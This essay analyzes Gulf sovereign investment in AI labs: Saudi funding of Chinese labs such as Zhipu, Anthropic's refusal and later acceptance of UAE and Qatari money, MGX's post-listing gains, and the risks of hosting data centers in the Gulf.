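The table lists three American deals and one Chinese deal since January 2025, when the US added Zhipu to the Entity List. The Chinese deal was in robotics, which may have looked less provocative than another language model company. Four deals are too few to show that Prosperity7 changed its approach, and it has not announced a withdrawal from China.

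US rules have also made money from other countries more useful to Chinese startups. Since January 2025 the United States has barred American investors from backing Chinese AI and chip companies, and China was introducing curbs too by May 2026, according to Fortune (2026). The American ban doesn't apply to a Saudi fund as such, but it can apply to Americans who direct such deals for a foreign fund. Prosperity7 therefore has a practical reason to keep its staff in New York and Palo Alto out of its Chinese investments.

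Still, Chinese labs don't appear to depend on Saudi money. Prosperity7 supplied about 2.5 percent of the 8.4 billion yuan that Zhipu raised before its listing. DeepSeek, another leading Chinese lab, was reportedly seeking up to $7.35 billion in its first outside funding round in 2026, which a Chinese government fund led. A Chinese lab with plenty of domestic funding may have little use for Gulf money, which is a reason to doubt the argument that money American labs refuse will go to Chinese ones.

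If Saudi investors are hedging between the United States and China, they have put most of their money in the United States and kept a small position in China. HUMAIN alone invested about 100 times as much in xAI as Prosperity7 did in Zhipu. PIF also has a holding in the Chinese company SenseTime, but no known Saudi investment in a Chinese AI lab comes close to HUMAIN's in xAI.

Zhipu's huge rise has made that small position harder to ignore. From January 2027, Prosperity7 will be free to sell its stake, which was worth about $1 billion in July. A sale could be ordinary profit-taking, so it wouldn't prove that Washington's pressure had worked. Keeping the shares, or using the proceeds to back another Chinese model developer, would be stronger evidence of a deliberate hedge than anything Prosperity7 has done so far.

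## Should US frontier labs take Gulf state money?

In March 2024, Anthropic, the San Francisco lab that develops Claude, ruled out Saudi buyers for a block of its shares. It has since raised money from state investors in Qatar and Abu Dhabi. OpenAI and xAI also have Gulf shareholders, but Anthropic is the most useful case because its chief executive, Dario Amodei, explained his reasons in a message to staff that a reporter obtained.

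### The FTX shares

FTX, the failed cryptocurrency exchange, had bought about 8 percent of Anthropic in 2021 for $500 million. FTX's administrators were selling the stake to repay its customers, and several sovereign wealth funds wanted it. Anthropic ruled out the Saudis, and one source said its executives had cited national security, according to CNBC's *Anthropic privately rules out Saudi Arabia as potential investor* (2024). PYMNTS's *FTX’s Stake in Anthropic Draws Sovereign Wealth Fund Investors* reported that Dario Amodei and his sister Daniela, Anthropic's president, had the right to challenge buyers but took no part in the fundraising.

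The administrators then sold $884 million of the shares. A company linked to Mubadala, an Abu Dhabi state investor, bought nearly $500 million of them.

The refusal cost Anthropic no money, since the proceeds went to FTX's estate whoever the buyer was. It is therefore weak evidence of what Anthropic would do if it needed the money itself.

CNBC's sources didn't explain why a Saudi shareholder would endanger national security and an Emirati one would not. Ties to China don't obviously account for the difference. In January 2024, Mike Gallagher, the Republican chair of the House committee on the Chinese Communist Party, had asked the Commerce Department to consider export restrictions on G42, an Abu Dhabi AI company, because of its Chinese connections. G42 said it was cutting those connections.

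### The Khashoggi murder and technology firms

A more obvious difference was Saudi Arabia's reputation. In October 2018 Saudi agents killed Jamal Khashoggi, a Saudi journalist who wrote for the Washington Post, in the kingdom's Istanbul consulate. US intelligence agencies later concluded that Crown Prince Mohammed bin Salman had approved an operation to capture or kill him. The crown prince denies ordering the murder.

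Some companies gave up Saudi money over the killing of the journalist Jamal Khashoggi in October 2018. Richard Branson suspended talks with PIF about a $1 billion investment in Virgin's space businesses, and the Hollywood agency Endeavor returned $400 million. Uber's chief executive stayed away from that month's investment conference in Riyadh, but Uber kept PIF as a shareholder and its governor as a director.

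Sam Altman, then president of the startup incubator Y Combinator and co-chair of OpenAI, suspended his role as an adviser to PIF's Neom project. In May 2025 he was among the technology executives who met the crown prince during President Trump's visit. Anthropic's leaders were absent, according to WIRED's *Anthropic CEO Says the Company Will Pursue Gulf State Investments After All*.

Jamal Khashoggi's murder may have influenced Anthropic's 2024 decision to refuse Saudi money, but CNBC's source mentioned only national security. According to Semafor's *UAE ups pre-IPO stake in Anthropic* (2026), the company first ruled out money from the whole region, on moral as well as security grounds. That account looks too broad, because a company linked to Mubadala bought more than half of the Anthropic shares that FTX sold in the same month as the decision.

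### Amodei's message

Amodei wrote to staff that Anthropic would seek investment from the United Arab Emirates (UAE) and Qatar. *Anthropic to Seek Gulf state Investments* (Oladimeji, 2025) dates the message to July 20, 2025.

His main argument was that Anthropic needed the capital. He estimated that "easily $100B or more" was available in the Middle East and thought the company would find it substantially harder to stay at the frontier without that money. By comparison, Anthropic's next funding round, that September, raised $13 billion from all investors.

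Amodei also argued that Anthropic was at a disadvantage because its lobbying against large data centers in the Middle East had failed. Anthropic had opposed them on the grounds that, without a central authority to block them, labs would compete to get closer to Gulf governments. He believed that most of its rivals were now willing to do their largest training runs in the region, and that Anthropic had to reduce that disadvantage, preferably by less objectionable means.

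To limit investors' leverage, he proposed accepting only a "narrowly scoped, purely financial investment." He conceded that even this could give investors "soft power," because a lab hoping for their money in the next round would find it harder to refuse them. He also worried that the largest sums might come with other demands. He proposed seeing how much Anthropic could raise without agreeing to any, which he guessed was still many billions, and holding firm if investors demanded more later.

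Amodei accepted that the investment would probably enrich "dictators" and called this "a real downside." But he thought it would be hard to run a company on the principle that no bad person should ever benefit from its success.

Amodei also expected accusations of hypocrisy. He replied that one can consistently support a ban on something and then reluctantly do it once the ban has failed and everyone else is doing it. That principle is reasonable, but it fits this case only loosely, because the ban Anthropic had wanted was on data centers, which Amodei still opposed building in the region. To justify taking investment, he needed his other argument, that selling shares is much less dangerous than handing over computing power.

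Saudi Arabia appears only once in WIRED's extracts from the message, in the phrase "UAE/Saudi," which refers to where other labs might train their models. The extracts don't name it as a possible investor, and WIRED noted that Anthropic had not said whether its position on Saudi money had changed. Little in Amodei's reasoning would distinguish Saudi Arabia from the UAE. He may still have held the objection from 2024, or there may have been no Saudi offer to discuss.

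### From the message to the listing

The Qatar Investment Authority, Qatar's sovereign wealth fund, joined Anthropic's $13 billion round in September 2025. It invested again in the $30 billion round of February 2026 and the $65 billion round of May, according to Zawya.

MGX, an Abu Dhabi technology investor founded by Mubadala and G42, already owned Anthropic shares when it co-led the February round. Days earlier, Bloomberg's *MGX Said to Near Investment in Anthropic’s $20 Billion Fundraise* (2026) had reported that MGX was in talks to invest hundreds of millions of dollars. The May announcement, published by the Singaporean fund GIC (2026), lists MGX among the significant investors.

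Anthropic listed on the Nasdaq on November 19, and MGX bought more shares in the offering. *From data centres to $20b Anthropic gain* (Varghese, 2026) reported that MGX had an unrealized gain of about $20 billion at that day's closing price of $97.17. The Associated Press valued Anthropic at roughly $1.75 trillion at that price, so MGX must own more than 1 percent of the company.

The investment reported in February can't account for most of that gain. That round valued Anthropic at $380 billion, and its valuation rose less than fivefold by the listing, so even $1 billion invested then would have gained less than $4 billion. MGX must have bought much of its stake earlier and more cheaply, or invested far more than the report suggested. It is unclear whether its holding includes the FTX shares that the Mubadala-linked company bought.

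Anthropic has no known Saudi shareholder. In June, Fortune (2026) listed sovereign wealth funds from Singapore, Qatar and Abu Dhabi among the company's backers, but none from Saudi Arabia. *Anthropic After the IPO* (Zinner, 2026) reports that the $26 billion of shares sold privately alongside the offering went to seven technology companies, including Google, Nvidia and Microsoft. The prospectus can't rule out a Saudi stake, because a fund with less than 5 percent generally wouldn't have to be named in it.

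The listing also ended Anthropic's ability to keep Saudi investors out. Anthropic (2026) reported that the offering came to 1.127 billion shares, and PIF can now buy them on the open market. If PIF held any at the end of December, they should appear in the Form 13F it files by mid-February 2027.

### OpenAI's Gulf investors

OpenAI has gone further with Abu Dhabi. MGX has invested in OpenAI repeatedly and co-led its $122 billion funding round. MGX also helps finance Stargate, the $500 billion data center project that OpenAI announced in January 2025. In May 2025, OpenAI said it would build a data center in Abu Dhabi.

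Neither OpenAI nor PIF has announced a deal from their 2025 talks. Semafor's June 2026 overview of Gulf stakes in the labs lists only one from Saudi Arabia, HUMAIN's in xAI. It isn't known who ended the talks, or whether the Khashoggi murder still mattered to Altman by then.

| Lab | Known Gulf state investors | Data center plans in the Gulf |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | MGX, QIA | Opposed them in 2025 |
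| OpenAI | MGX | Abu Dhabi |
| xAI | MGX, QIA, HUMAIN | Saudi Arabia |

### Would Gulf shareholders have influence or access?

Critics of Gulf investment worry first about leverage. MGX's chairman, for example, is Sheikh Tahnoon bin Zayed, who is also the UAE's national security adviser. Amodei's point about soft power makes the concern more serious, because a government that might finance a company's next round can influence it without a board seat.

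Defenders can reply that the stakes are small and passive, and Anthropic's share structure supports this reply. A company owned by the seven co-founders has 50.1 percent of the general shareholder vote, according to Anthropic's *Amendment No. 3 to Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026). A separate trust, whose members have no financial interest in Anthropic, elects a majority of the board. Zinner explains that the general vote fills only three of the seven board seats, and that the founders can outvote all the public shareholders even on those. Each 1 percent of Anthropic held in ordinary shares carries about 0.7 percent of the general vote.

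Soft power is harder to measure, and there is no public evidence that a Gulf shareholder has changed a decision at Anthropic or OpenAI. Anthropic's position on data centers is a useful test because Gulf governments had reason to want it softened. In May 2026, after MGX and QIA had invested, Anthropic published a policy paper arguing that democracies must stay ahead of authoritarian governments in AI. *Anthropic Says We Must Stop Authoritarian AI* (Biddle, 2026), in The Intercept, describes the paper as embracing "data center nationalism." The investors don't appear to have changed Anthropic's public position on that issue.

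But the paper concentrated on China and didn't mention Abu Dhabi's stake. This could be deference to a shareholder, which would leave little evidence, or it could simply reflect Washington's priorities.

A shareholder might also gain access to technology. The usual reply is that CFIUS screens foreign investments, and the Rain AI case suggests it will act against a Gulf fund. Screening works better against this risk than against soft power, because CFIUS can check for contractual rights to technical information but can't detect a lab's unspoken hope of future funding.

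MGX's board discussed strong revenue growth at Anthropic and OpenAI in October, before Anthropic listed. Large investors routinely see revenue figures, which don't reveal a model's weights, the learned numbers needed to run a copy of it. No public evidence shows that a Gulf shareholder has obtained weights or research secrets from a US frontier lab. Still, a state investor with stakes in three competing labs could learn a good deal from ordinary financial reports.

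### Profit and double standards

MGX's $20 billion gain supports the objection that labs enrich repressive governments. The gain is large even for a firm targeting more than $100 billion in assets, according to Bloomberg's *OpenAI, Anthropic Deals Power Abu Dhabi’s $100 Billion AI Bet* (2026). It is still unrealized, but the shares now trade publicly, so MGX should eventually be able to turn it into cash.

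Amodei's reply, that no business can keep all bad people from benefiting, is true but not enough to justify taking Abu Dhabi's money. Unlike a listed company, which can't choose who buys its shares on an exchange, a private company can choose whom to invite into a funding round, as Anthropic had already done by excluding the Saudis. Anthropic could have denied Abu Dhabi at least part of this profit, so the question is how much doing so would have hurt the company.

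Biddle argues that Anthropic applies a double standard by warning about authoritarian AI while a "repressive and authoritarian monarchy" owns part of the company. In 2025, The Decoder's *Anthropic’s CEO admits compromising with authoritarian regimes to secure AI funding* had similarly compared the message to staff with Amodei's earlier statement that democracies must be able to set the terms on which powerful AI arrives.

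Anthropic can answer that its warnings concern who controls the technology, and that a shareholder with few votes doesn't control it. The distinction is real, and Amodei drew it before the critics did. The answer would be more convincing if Anthropic discussed its Gulf investors openly when it writes about authoritarian governments. Biddle notes that the company seldom acknowledges Abu Dhabi's stake in public.

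### Competitors, capital and China

The strength of Amodei's case for taking the money depends on how badly Anthropic needed it. He had good reason to worry in July 2025, because MGX was already backing OpenAI's data centers and a lab that refused such investors would have had to raise the same sums elsewhere or fall behind.

The argument had become much weaker by the time of the listing. *Anthropic Files Its S-1* (Mowshowitz, 2026) reports that Anthropic had raised $141 billion and still had $131 billion on hand. That was nearly twice the $70.7 billion in contractual commitments due in the 12 months after September. The offering and private sale then added about $117 billion, and investors ordered close to seven times the shares on offer, according to Bloomberg. Anthropic could almost certainly have sold its shares without MGX.

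Two points favor taking Gulf money. Anthropic has committed to spend roughly $900 billion over the longer term, nearly all of it on computing, so it may need outside money again. Gulf money in 2025 may also have helped it reach the point where it no longer needed that money. This is hard to judge because neither QIA nor MGX has published what it paid in each round.

Another argument for accepting the money is that Gulf states would otherwise invest it in China. US officials have made this argument mostly about chips. David Sacks, President Trump's AI adviser, defended chip sales to the Gulf in 2025 by arguing that refusing would push those countries toward Chinese suppliers. The argument is less persuasive for selling shares, because little Saudi money has gone to Chinese labs and they seem to have little need for it. Judging by Saudi investments so far, Saudi money that a US lab turns down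 is more likely to go to an American rival.

### Data centers and chips

Data centers raise different risks from shares. A government that hosts a lab's chips could seize them, cut their power, demand computing time or let a third country use them, whereas owning 1 percent of the lab wouldn't let it switch off the lab's models. If the lab keeps its model weights on those machines, it also has to protect the weights in a foreign country. The war with Iran added the risk that an enemy might attack the buildings.

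In May 2025 the Senate's Democratic leader, Chuck Schumer, criticized the Trump administration's chip deals with Saudi Arabia and the UAE because he saw no clear plan for keeping the technology from China. Amodei's broader fear was that the Gulf governments themselves could use the chips to gain military dominance or leverage over democracies.

A lab short of electricity might want a site in the Gulf even if it had all the money it needed. Al-Rumayyan's pitch for Saudi Arabia as an AI hub rested partly on energy. In *Gulf States Retain Advantages in the AI Race Despite War*, a paper for Rice University's Baker Institute, Alexander (2026) considers the Gulf states well placed to play a major role in developing and using AI.

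A lab can in principle sell shares to a Gulf fund and keep its chips at home, as Amodei proposed, but Saudi Arabia often wants both shares in the lab and chips in the kingdom. Semafor's *Saudi’s HUMAIN invests $3B in Elon Musk’s xAI* (2026) reported that, besides the investment and the planned Saudi data center, HUMAIN and xAI intend to deploy the Grok models in the kingdom.

HUMAIN's chief executive, Tareq Amin, called the xAI investment "a home run" and plans a venture fund that could exceed $10 billion, according to Semafor's *Saudi AI firm HUMAIN to launch giant global VC fund this year*. The fund will back companies that commit to using Saudi data centers. Amodei worried in 2025 that the largest Gulf investments would come with demands like this one, and a lab that accepted these terms could no longer call the investment purely financial.
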